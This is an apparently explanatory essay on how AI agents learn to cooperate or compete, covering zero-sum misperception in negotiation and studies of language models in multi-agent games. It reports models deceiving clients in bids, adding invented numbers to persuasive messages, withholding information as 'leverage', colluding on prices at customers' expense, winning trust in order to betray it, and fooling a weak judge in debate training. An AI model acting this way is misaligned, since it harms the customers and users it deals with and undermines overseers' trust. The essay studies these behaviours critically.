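### Players who don't hit back

All these agents learned and played with other programs, mostly in two-player games with a handful of possible moves. A Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds gives an agent time to test its co-player, punish it and make peace, but a person buying a car or renting a flat may deal with the other side only once. None of the experiments tested how people respond to a punishing move, which they may interpret as hostility or not recognize as punishment.

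A more serious problem is that much of this cooperation depends on mutual pressure. Weis and colleagues' agents cooperate because each can make defection less rewarding for the other. A co-player that always cooperates applies no such pressure, so the best response to it is to defect. Meulemans and colleagues saw this kind of exploitation in a two-player version of Cleanup, where learning-aware agents got naive ones to do more of the river cleaning. The naive agents still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods.

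Advantage Alignment agents also take advantage of generous partners. When dividing hats, books and balls with a player that always cooperated, they scored 134 points and the cooperator scored 103. A player that always defected was much harsher, scoring 142 and leaving the cooperator with 68, but the agents' behavior is still concerning if the generous partner is a person who trusts them.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fixed concern for the co-player's payoff wouldn't let an agent resist defectors without also exploiting cooperators, because the one-third threshold for the social weight is the same for both. The agent has to respond to what each co-player does, as tit-for-tat does.

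Of these agents, only the enforcer has a training target that directly rules out exploitation, because taking advantage of a generous partner would make the payoffs unequal. Reciprocators come close, because their extra reward penalises them for harming a co-player that has treated them well. But Zhou and colleagues found that this protection weakens when a co-player becomes predictably cooperative. The Reciprocator then receives little reward for returning the cooperation and begins to exploit the co-player, until the co-player defects more often and the cycle starts again. A person who never retaliated would therefore have no way to end the exploitation.

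## Games that players mistake for zero-sum

An agent that is able to reciprocate can still miss a joint gain because it doesn't recognize that one is available. Zero-sum misperception means treating a game with joint gains as if one side could gain only what the other loses. People often do this when they negotiate, and sometimes when they think about ordinary purchases. Some language models withhold help even when giving it would not lower their own payoff, but it is less clear that zero-sum misperception is the reason.

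### Seeing only the conflict

Any two-player game can be split into a common part and a zero-sum part. A player who mistakes the game for zero-sum acts on the zero-sum part alone, as if its social weight λ were −1. In the zero-sum part of the Stag Hunt, hunting hare earns 0.6 points more than hunting stag, whatever the other hunter does. The player therefore hunts hare even when its partner is certain to hunt stag. As a result, it earns 1 point less than if both had hunted stag, and its partner earns 2.2 less. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mistake doesn't change a selfish player's choice, since it would defect anyway.

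A player may treat a game as zero-sum because of a false belief or a wish to win. A player with the false belief wants a high payoff for itself but assumes that the co-player's payoffs are the reverse of its own. A player who wishes to win may understand the payoffs and still prefer to finish ahead. Only the false belief is strictly a misperception. Telling the player what the co-player wants should correct that belief but would not change a wish to win.

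*Zero-sum mindset and its discontents* (2021) points out that zero-sum thinking suits situations that really are zero-sum, but that such situations are rare and usually depend on taking a narrow view. For example, only one player can win a tennis match, but both get exercise and practice.

### A job negotiation

Suppose a candidate, A, and an employer, B, have four issues to settle. They have 10 points of pay to divide. Both want the same start date, which is worth 4 points to each, but neither knows that the other wants it. A wants long holidays (worth 6 to A) and B wants short ones (worth 2 to B). A wants to work from home (worth 2 to A) and B wants A in the office (worth 6 to B).

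If two negotiators, A and B, assume that their interests conflict on every issue, they might meet halfway on each one. They would do better to choose the date both want, give A the holidays and let B decide on remote work.

| Issue | Split evenly: A, B | Joint gains found: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Start date | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Holidays | 3, 1 | 6, 0 |
| Remote work | 1, 3 | 0, 6 |
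| Total | 11, 11 | 15, 15 |

Each side gains 4 points, 2 from the start date and 2 from swapping holidays for remote work. Splitting each issue into its common and zero-sum parts shows why a player might miss both gains. The next table shows the effect of settling an issue entirely A's way rather than entirely against A.

| Issue | Change for A | Change for B | Common part | Zero-sum part, for A |
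|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Start date | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Holidays | 6 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Remote work | 2 | −6 | −2 | 4 |

In the zero-sum part, the start date is worth nothing, and holidays and remote work are worth the same. A player who looks only at that part has no reason to care about the date or to trade holidays for remote work, and is indifferent between both players getting 11 points and both getting 15.

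A player with the false belief makes a slightly different mistake. If A assumes that B's payoffs are the reverse of A's own, A expects B to care more about holidays than remote work and to want a different start date. If B then accepts A's date, A sees it as a concession and might give up 2 points of pay for something B wanted all along.

### Negotiators who miss what they share

Psychologists use the term "fixed-pie error" for the assumption that the other side's interests directly oppose one's own (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992, *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*). In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) found that a substantial number of negotiators didn't notice when their interests were completely compatible with the other side's, and settled for worse deals as a result. They distinguish this "incompatibility error", such as missing the shared start date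 in the job negotiation, from a "fixed-sum error", such as missing the swap. The two errors appeared to be unrelated, so someone who has learned to look for swaps may still overlook a shared preference.

The newsletter article Negotiation's *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2003) reports that in an exercise with two issues on which both sides preferred the same outcome, 39 per cent of pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one issue. Even negotiators in the pairs that got both right often believed that they had beaten the other side. The article warns that such mistakes can make negotiators overconfident in their powers of persuasion. A program that learned only from its own final score would have a similar problem, because the score doesn't show whether the other side also gained.

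The article adds that negotiators tend to play down an opponent's concessions. Thompson and Loewenstein describe the bind this creates, since the talks fail if neither side concedes.

Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that people commonly settle on lose-lose agreements, which are worse for both sides than another deal they could have made.

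A false belief at the start need not ruin a negotiation. In *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990), Thompson and Hastie asked people to think aloud as they negotiated. They concluded that the outcome depends on whether negotiators discover their mistake early, and considered the first five minutes critical. An agent would likewise need a chance to find out what its co-player wants before committing.

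Goodwill doesn't reliably help negotiators see the interests they share. Thompson and DeHarpport (1998), in *Relationships, goal incompatibility, and communal orientation relationships in negotiations*, studied friends who negotiated with each other. Pairs were most likely to find their joint interests if they saw the task as a problem to solve and were similar in communal orientation, roughly how much a person expects friends to look after each other's needs. Friends who differed in communal orientation were much worse at finding compatible issues.

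### Purchases that seem to have a loser

*Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Johnson, Zhang and Keil, 2018) tested whether people see joint gains in everyday exchanges. Participants read descriptions of eight purchases, such as a $30 shirt or a $15 haircut, and four barters, such as a bottle of soy sauce for a bottle of vinegar. They rated how much better or worse off each exchange had left each person, on a scale from −5 to 5. Economists would expect both sides to gain, since both took part voluntarily and the descriptions mention no deception.

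Of the 86 participants left after exclusions, 88 per cent gave ratings that made at least one of the 12 exchanges zero-sum or worse. This figure can make such ratings seem more common than they were, because a single low rating was enough for a participant to be counted. On average, participants rated about 1.5 of the 8 purchases and 2.1 of the 4 barters this way, or roughly 30 per cent of all exchanges.

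Participants thought that buyers had lost in 2.54 of the 8 purchases on average, but sellers in only 0.49. In barters, they often thought that nobody's position had changed. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people treat money as valuable in itself, so whoever receives it seems to win. The title of the journal version, *Win–win denial* (2021), describes the mistake better than "zero-sum thinking" does, because someone who believes that swapping soy sauce for vinegar benefits nobody doesn't think that one side gains at the other's expense.

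Participants may have taken "better off" to mean richer. When the researchers asked instead how much each person had "benefited", participants judged, on average, that buyers lost in 1.21 purchases and sellers in 0.35, according to the supplement to *Win–Win Denial* (2021). The wording therefore explains much of the buyers' apparent losses, but not the difference between buyers and sellers.

Johnson and colleagues gave another group the same exchanges with a reason for each, such as that Sally bought the shirt because she wanted it. In this group, 39 per cent of participants rated at least one exchange zero-sum or worse, compared with 88 per cent of those given no reasons. More detailed reasons, such as that Sally loves a singer who once wore a shirt like it, did no better, at 41 per cent. Sally obviously wanted the shirt, since she bought it, so people seem to have the information they need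 but don't think about the exchange from the buyer's side.

### Students who compared scores

Players can also pass up joint gains when they know the payoffs. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes pairs of students playing several dozen rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in class. Axelrod told them to collect as many points as they could, as if each were worth a dollar, and not to care whether they scored slightly more or less than the other player. The students compared scores anyway. Sooner or later one defected to get ahead, the other defected to avoid falling behind, and cooperation broke down.

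A player who judges a game by the gap between the scores can mistake a bad result for a good one. Suppose a student plays 40 rounds against tit-for-tat, with the payoffs used so far. If the student always cooperates, both players end with 40 points. If the student always defects, the student finishes 2 points ahead, 1.5 to −0.5, but with 38.5 fewer points than by always cooperating.

Axelrod recommends that players instead compare their score with what someone else could have earned in their position against the same co-player. Tit-for-tat does well by this standard. It won both of his computer tournaments, against 14 entries and then 62, without ever outscoring the player it faced. In his short version of the book, he says it succeeds by drawing cooperation out of others rather than by defeating them.

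This was a classroom observation, and Axelrod gives no figures for how often it happened. The students' behavior also looks more like a wish to win than a false belief, since his instructions told them exactly what counted. Explaining the payoffs again would probably not have helped, although hiding the other player's score might have.

### Language models that withhold free help

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests language models in a game where agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds as employees of a fictional company, with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, each of which requires four particular pieces, and earns $10,000 of revenue for every task it completes. Agents can request pieces, send pieces and submit tasks as often as they like without penalty, and they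 keep a copy of any piece they send. A public directory lists who holds what. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others.

Sending a piece doesn't change the sender's payoff and can raise the recipient's. Ignoring any hope of favours in return, an agent with a positive social weight (λ) should therefore send it, an agent with λ = 0 has no reason either way, and only an agent with a negative λ has a reason to withhold it. The instructions amount to λ = 1.

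A simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits every finished task completes 204 tasks on average. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17 per cent of this optimum, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Yadav and colleagues found no relation between a model's general ability and how many tasks it completed, though eight models are too few to rule one out.

An agent could do badly because it is unwilling to help or because it plays incompetently. To separate the two, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program sent all the requests, so the agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks. In the other, the program answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The researchers also searched the agents' private notes for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage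 or putting their own tasks first.

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated | Notes with such phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 8.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 0.1% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 39.3% |
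| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 0.3% |

The first three columns of results are percentages of the optimum. When the program answered requests for it, o3 did almost perfectly, so it could evidently ask for what it needed and submit its work. It did badly when it had to answer requests itself, even though the program made all the requests. Gemini-2.5-Flash was good at answering requests but bad at making them.

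The notes suggest that o3 treated information as something to bargain with. It used words such as "leverage", "trade" and "bargaining position" 27 times per 1,000 words, compared with about once for Gemini-2.5-Pro. In one note, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini-2.5-Pro planned to answer other agents' requests first to build goodwill.

The researchers then tried three changes to the game. The first gave agents brief instructions to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks immediately. The second paid agents a $1,000 bonus for each piece they shared. The third hid public system messages, each agent's own earlier notes and the board that showed every agent's revenue. The table gives the change in completed tasks for five of the models.

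| Model | Explicit instructions | Sharing bonus | Board, messages and notes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |

The bonus helped o3 most, raising it from 34 tasks to 100, still about half the optimum. Yadav and colleagues suggest that seeing the others' revenue makes some weaker models competitive, while stronger cooperators use it to coordinate. The experiment can't establish this because it hid three things at once, any of which could have caused the difference. For o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, the changes are also within the variation between runs.

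### Rivalry, barter or confusion

These results show that some models don't cooperate when instructed to, even when they would lose nothing by it. The results are weaker evidence that the models mistook the game for zero-sum.

The response to the bonus counts against strong rivalry. A task worth $10,000 needs four pieces, so each piece is worth $2,500 to the recipient on average. With the bonus, sending a piece changes the sender's reward by

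1,000 + 2,500 × λ,

which is positive when λ is above −0.4. An agent that cared only about finishing ahead (λ = −1) would still withhold the piece, because it would gain $1,000 and its rival $2,500. Much of o3's withholding therefore looks closer to indifference than to rivalry. The bonus may also have worked partly as a hint about what the designers wanted, since plain instructions helped too.

The wording of o3's notes suggests barter rather than pure conflict. Someone who looks for a trade expects both sides to gain, and so doesn't see the game as zero-sum. A selfish agent could have a reason to withhold information if it expected others to offer something in return. On this reading, o3 recognised the joint gains but tried to bargain over them, when everyone would have done better by sharing information freely.

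It may also have misunderstood what sending involves. In another note, it proposes waiting for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although a sender keeps its copy. The standard prompt, as printed in the paper, describes sending as a "transfer" and doesn't mention that the sender keeps a copy. An agent could work this out by checking its own list of information after sending something. The prompt also showed each agent's revenue in dollars beside everyone else's, although Yadav and colleagues write that nothing in the environment suggested a market.

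Some of the shortfall has causes other than withholding. In normal play, o3 submitted only 45 per cent of the tasks for which it had every piece, so it lost revenue of its own. GPT-5-mini answered a smaller share of requests than o3 (45 per cent compared with 60) but completed more than twice as many tasks. o3-mini, which almost never mentioned leverage in its notes, fell from 50 to 17 per cent of the optimum when the program sent the requests automatically. This change shouldn't make an agent less willing to help, but there may have been too many requests for o3-mini to handle.

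A mixture of misplaced bargaining and confusion most likely explains o3's behavior, and there is little sign that it wanted to beat the others. A further experiment could test this by adding a sentence to the prompt explaining that senders keep their copies, by hiding only the revenue board, or by asking agents, before they decide whether to send a piece, who would gain and who would lose if they did. All eight models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

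### Disguising joint gains

A designer who wants agents to notice joint gains could train them on games that look more competitive than they are. This is a proposal rather than an established method. The studies above tested how people or already trained models respond to scores, wording and stated reasons, but they did not train agents to recognize when a game is less competitive than it looks.

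The simplest way to make a non-zero-sum game look zero-sum is to add a scoreboard. Two agents could play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a display showing who is ahead. Each agent's reward must still depend only on its own points, because if the designer adds a bonus for finishing first, caring about the gap in points is no longer a mistake.

Wording can also make a game look zero-sum when it isn't. The instructions for the job negotiation could call B an opponent and the outcome a victory or defeat, without changing any payoffs. An agent that learned to work from the payoffs would still look for a deal worth 15 points to each side.

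The test is harder and more realistic if preferences are hidden, so that each agent knows what every issue is worth to itself but has to find out what it is worth to the co-player. Thompson and Hastie's distinction is a reason to include both issues on which the players want the same thing, such as the start date, and issues they value differently, such as holidays and remote work, because an agent that is good at finding one kind of gain may not be good at finding the other. The agents would also need time to talk before committing.

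### Why disguised games need zero-sum twins

If every competitive-looking game in training contained hidden joint gains, agents could learn to assume that joint gains always exist. The designer therefore also needs games that look the same but are zero-sum.

In a simple variant of the job negotiation, A's values stay the same but B's become their exact reverse. B wants a different start date, worth 4 points, and now values the holidays at 6 and remote work at 2. Whatever they agree on, their points add up to 22. Splitting every issue gives each of them 11 points, as in the original. Since A's own values are also unchanged, A can tell the two games apart only by learning what B wants.

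Suppose A wrongly assumes that the twin contains joint gains and lets B choose the start date because A thinks they probably want the same one. If they split everything else, A gets 9 points and B gets 13. The table compares three ways of playing, assuming that B agrees to the better deal in the original game and exploits A's mistake in the twin.

| How A plays | Original | Twin | Average if half the games are twins |
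|---|---|---|---|
| Always splits every issue | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Always assumes joint gains | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| Finds out what B wants first | 15 | 11 | 13 |

Without any twins, an agent that always assumes joint gains earns 15 points, the same as one that investigates first, so training doesn't reward investigating. If half the games are twins, investigating earns 1 point more than always assuming joint gains. If two-thirds are twins, both shortcuts average 11 points and investigating averages about 12.3. The best proportion depends on the payoffs, but some twins are necessary for investigating to earn more than always assuming joint gains.

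A can test which game it is playing by offering B a choice between two concessions that would lose A the same number of points. Starting from an even split, A could give up another sixth of the holidays or the remaining half of remote work, and would lose 1 point either way. In the original game, the holidays would bring B only a third of a point and remote work would bring 3, so B should strongly prefer remote work. In the twin, each would bring B 1 point. B could still bluff, so A might need to make more than one such offer to be confident.

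Researchers have already built parts of this. In Liao, Tomlin and Klein's negotiation experiment, the version at λ = −1 is zero-sum but otherwise the same as the others, though no copy of the model had to work out which version it was playing. The trading game in *SPIRAL* is competitive but looks cooperative.

The same scoreboards, competitive wording and friendly wording should appear in both positive-sum and zero-sum games. Otherwise, an agent could learn to treat the word "opponent" as a sign that cooperation will benefit it.

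If the appearance of training games gave no information about their incentives, agents could learn to ignore useful warnings. Outside training, people who describe a negotiation as a fight often do intend to fight. A designer could instead make the wording accurate in most games, so that agents use it as a first guess and then check what the other side wants.

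## Whether competitive training makes agents harmful

An agent rewarded for winning learns to lie, pressure weaker players or fix prices if doing so wins more than fair play. The objection to competitive training is that the agent may keep doing these things when it is supposed to be helping. For example, an agent that learned to bluff in poker, where bluffing harms nobody outside the game, might also mislead a colleague about how much of a job it has finished.

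### Models trained to win customers, voters and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same Amazon product, two speeches for the same election candidate or two posts about the same news story. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 members of the audience, each with a short biography, and each chose one of the two messages. (One of the paper's sample biographies is Dorothy's from *The Wizard of Oz*.)

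The researchers trained the model to write more like the message most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. They prompted the model to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

They then compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items for each task, and had GPT-4o check every message for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained one exceeded 50 per cent.

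| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Harmful content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misleading claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misleading claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Numbers not in the source | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | | Populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Numbers not in the source | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| | | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
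| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Numbers not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Numbers not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, but most of the increases were small. The largest increase in the paper, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, was from about 2 posts in 100 containing an invented number to about 5. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024, while its sales barely changed. Llama's posts won more likes and contained fewer invented numbers.

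The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised Llama's win rate by 6.3 points increased its misleading claims by only 5.7 per cent.

The checks are fairly crude. The disinformation check flagged a message only if it contained a number that wasn't in the source. It could catch a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but not a lie without numbers. The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back", which a candidate can use honestly. When El and Zou labelled 100 messages by hand, they mostly agreed with GPT-4o, although it missed 4 of the 10 posts they thought encouraged unsafe acts.

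The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. This was close to the result with the simulated audience.

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment, so the main qualification comes from El and Zou's own rerun, which described the audience only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a town or the country. Populist language rose by 19 per cent on average and misleading sales claims by 18 per cent. Invented numbers in election speeches didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6 per cent.

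### Competing for someone else's approval

The contest between the two messages was zero-sum, since each vote for one was a vote lost by the other. But unlike chess or matching pennies, it also had an audience with something at stake. A customer who buys a phone case because the pitch wrongly says it is silicone is worse off, and the model's reward doesn't count that loss.

The model also wrote both messages itself and learned from whichever the audience liked more, much as assistants do in reinforcement learning from human feedback, so it had no opponent looking for its weaknesses. The audience saw the messages but not the source, so it couldn't penalise invented details. The harm may therefore come from seeking the approval of people who can't check the facts, which can also happen when an assistant has no rival. Training the same models on ratings of single messages would help to show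 whether competition or approval-seeking causes the harm.

### Bidders who learn to lie

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models bid for contracts. GPT-4o played the client and chose between two bidders based on what they said, without seeing what either could do. After a session, the agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. It learned from competition, but its weights didn't change, so this wasn't training in the usual sense.

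When the prompt didn't mention deception, the six models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions before they revised their instructions. After the revisions, their average win rate rose from 6 to 37 per cent, and the share of turns containing deception rose from 48 to 63 per cent. Competition therefore seems to have strengthened an existing tendency to deceive.

Telling agents to favour honesty when they revised their instructions had mixed results. With this guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every bid and used deception in only about 40 per cent of its turns. But Gemini and another model, Kimi K2, made more than 5 deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after revising without guidance. They apparently made more false claims in fewer turns.

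Supporters of competitive training could reply that designers should mark which tactics a game permits, so that an agent learns that bluffing is acceptable in poker but not in a sales pitch. Ying and colleagues tested something close to this with a second version of their game, which told agents that they could deceive. Deceptive turns were initially 18 percentage points more common with permission than without. After the agents revised their instructions and adapted to winning, the difference fell to 13 points. Neither version prohibited deception, so the experiment can't show whether agents would obey a clear ban.

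### Price-fixing as cooperation

Collusion is a different kind of harm, because players in a two-player zero-sum game have nothing to gain by colluding. Two shops that collude to keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) uses a simulated market that shows this. Two sellers make similar products at a cost of 1 per unit, and customers buy from either or from neither. If both charge 1.47, neither can earn more by changing its price alone. A single owner of both businesses would charge about 1.93. The demand formula gives these profits, with the seller's first and the rival's second.

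| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 1.93** | 33.7, 33.7 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| **Seller charges 1.47** | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means charging the high price. If both sellers move from the low price to the high one, together they gain about 23, while their customers' surplus (what the products are worth to them minus what they pay) falls by about 39.

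A seller that undercuts a rival charging 1.93 gains about 3 in profit, while the rival loses about 22. A seller that gives the rival's profit more than about a seventh of the weight it gives its own will therefore keep its price high too. Training agents to care about their co-players could make collusion more likely, unless the agents are also rewarded for benefiting customers.

Agents trained only on their own profits can also learn to collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites several studies in which programs that learn independently reached prices above the competitive level in repeated pricing games. Selfish learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma often end up defecting instead, so the outcome depends heavily on the learning algorithm. The paper also describes field evidence from German petrol stations. In local markets with two rivals, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing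 software, but not when only one did.

Language models can set prices above the competitive level without any training in the market. Garra describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. The prompts told them to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention colluding, yet prices settled above the competitive level. When the researchers added a concern about price wars to an agent's notes, it charged more. Garra repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the prompt that produced the higher prices, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent of runs ended above the monopoly price. With the other prompt, 29 per cent ended above the competitive price.

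Agents that can write to each other may propose a deal outright. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails between language models running rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to a competitor that they align their prices, with water at $3. The researchers classed 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned, and about a fifth of those involved collusion. The agents were told to run a profitable business, and their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited such conduct.

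Most of the other misaligned emails contained false statements, often about past payments. The researchers had a summary of the agent's reasoning for 131 of these emails, and their main classifier found no clear intent to deceive in any of them. Some of the false statements may therefore be bookkeeping mistakes. The study had no comparison group of agents that emailed each other without competing, so it can't show that competition caused the misaligned emails.

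Of the replies to the objection, penalties have been tested most directly here. Garra tried three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that set prices at random pushed prices below the competitive level for a three-seller market. The study was small, and its agents learned from the penalties only within a run. It also concerned prices, which a regulator can see. A penalty for lying works only on lies that somebody detects, and training could favour lies that go undetected.

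Collusion may also break down without a penalty. Suppose that sellers in the market above can charge only the two prices and that one undercut ends cooperation for good. A seller then keeps its price high only if it values profit in the next period at more than about 21 per cent of the same profit now. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a similar model to argue that when sellers differ in patience, the less patient one has more reason to undercut, which makes high prices harder to sustain.

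### Shaping a player who can't shape back

Opponent shaping, where an agent learns to influence what its co-player learns, can produce cooperation between equals because each can penalize the other for exploiting it. A weaker co-player adapts to the agent but has little influence over what the agent learns, so the same training rewards the agent for teaching the co-player whatever habits benefit the agent most.

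Suppose a person lends an agent 1 coin, and the agent triples it. A fair agent returns 2 coins and keeps 1, so each gains a coin. The person doubles the loan after each fair return, and the game ends after four rounds or as soon as the agent keeps everything.

| What the agent does | Agent's gain | Person's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything in the first round | 3 | −1 |
| Plays fairly throughout | 15 | 15 |
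| Plays fairly for three rounds, then keeps everything | 31 | −1 |

An agent that maximises its own gain is generous for three rounds so that the person will lend it 8 coins in the fourth, when it betrays them. During the first three rounds, it behaves exactly like an honest agent. If the two expected to keep dealing with each other, the person could deter the betrayal by threatening to stop lending.

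In 2020, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan showed that a program can learn to steer people's choices. They trained a neural network to imitate how people learn in simple games, trained a second program to influence that network, and then had the second program play real people. It learned to build trust and then betray it when rewarded for its own earnings, and it guided people towards more equal shares when rewarded for a fair outcome. The skill was similar in both cases, so the danger depends heavily on what the designer rewards.

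More capable models don't always exploit less capable ones. Li and colleagues found no sign that more capable models sent more misaligned emails to less capable ones, but those models had no training in shaping their competitors.

Keeping agents away from manipulation altogether also has a drawback, because an agent that can't recognise manipulation can't resist it. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recognition can be taught, using games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which some players hide which side they are on. Rewarding a model only for winning was unreliable. In Werewolf, where a win scored 1 and a loss 0, the model's average reward reached 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38.

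Rewarding models for working out who was on which side did much better. Qwen2.5-7B read transcripts of Avalon games, and its accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 per cent. A designer may therefore be able to teach an agent to spot deception without rewarding it for deceiving. The paper is a draft, with one result marked as a placeholder, and it doesn't test whether the trained models are harder to cheat in a negotiation. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to sway other players' votes, a skill useful to a manipulator.

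### Whether the habits spread

The objection is most serious if habits from competitive games appear in cooperative work, and there is little evidence that they do. Ying and colleagues took strategies that agents had developed in one bidding scenario and tried them in nine others. Two models guided towards deception won every new bid, while one guided towards honesty won 67 per cent. This suggests that deception transfers easily between contests, but all of the new tasks were also bids for contracts, so the study did not test whether it transfers to cooperative work.

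El and Zou cite work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples began to behave harmfully in unrelated tasks. Training a model to win at poker may not have the same effect, because the rules of poker allow bluffing, whereas the unsafe examples were themselves harmful. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, poker training did not visibly damage teamwork, but the teammates had no reason to deceive each other.

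Competition can also train dishonesty out of a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model, Alice, solves maths problems and another, Bob, criticises her solutions before a judge. The researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but during training she began solving the problems correctly instead. They also instructed Bob to behave badly. When they weakened the judge, Bob kept inventing errors in Alice's work and the judge kept believing him. Like the audience in *Moloch's Bargain*, this judge often couldn't tell when a model was lying, so training continued to reward lying.

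## How to test whether an agent has learned both

An agent's training reward is a poor guide to whether it can both cooperate and protect itself, because the reward depends on the co-players it trained with. When an agent plays a two-player zero-sum game against a copy of itself, the two rewards always add up to zero, so their average stays at zero however skilful the agent becomes. In a cooperative game the reward rises with practice, but part of the rise may come from the agents getting used to each other. For example, the language model that learned to divide coins on a shared reward did very well with a copy of itself, but that score did not show how badly a selfish opponent would exploit it.

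Researchers normally test image-recognition programs on images that were not in the training data. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) test agents the same way, with co-players they did not meet in training.

### How Melting Pot works

Each Melting Pot test combines a physical setting with a population of unfamiliar co-players. The setting, or substrate, is a map, the objects on it and the rules for how they behave. In Clean Up, for example, fruit grows only if somebody cleans the river. Researchers can train their agents in the setting by any method and for any length of time.

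The co-players, or background population, stay hidden until the test. Leibo and colleagues rewarded programs for events such as eating an apple or zapping another player, then combined the resulting behaviours with simple code. One of these co-players cleans the river in Clean Up only while other players are cleaning it.

The test then mixes the two groups in different proportions. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car company that can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In resident mode, the agents under test are the majority, and the test shows whether a few strangers can disrupt their cooperation. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to fit in with the other players' habits. In universalisation mode, every player is a copy of the same agent, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that. The agents'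 networks don't change during a test, so the agents can adapt only by responding to what they see in the game.

The score is the average reward of the agents under test. If six of them play with two bots, the researchers average the six rewards and ignore the other two. They then rescale the results so that the worst agent in each test gets 0 and the best gets 1. The total reward of all the players would not work as a score across the suite because it is always zero in a zero-sum game, as Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) note in *Melting Pot 2.0*. But because the score ignores the bots' rewards, an agent loses nothing by exploiting them. Leibo and colleagues therefore also record how much the bots earn and how equally they share it.

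The program draws the agents for each test at random from the trained population, so the population can't rely on a fixed division of labour. In one game about chemical reactions, agents trained with one algorithm did well in training and in most tests but badly in universalisation mode. Some of them had learned specialised jobs that were useful only if other agents did the rest.

### Selfish and shared-reward agents among strangers

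Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms in 21 settings and tested them in about 85 scenarios. Each algorithm had a selfish version, which learned from individual rewards, and a shared-reward version, which the researchers left out in zero-sum settings.

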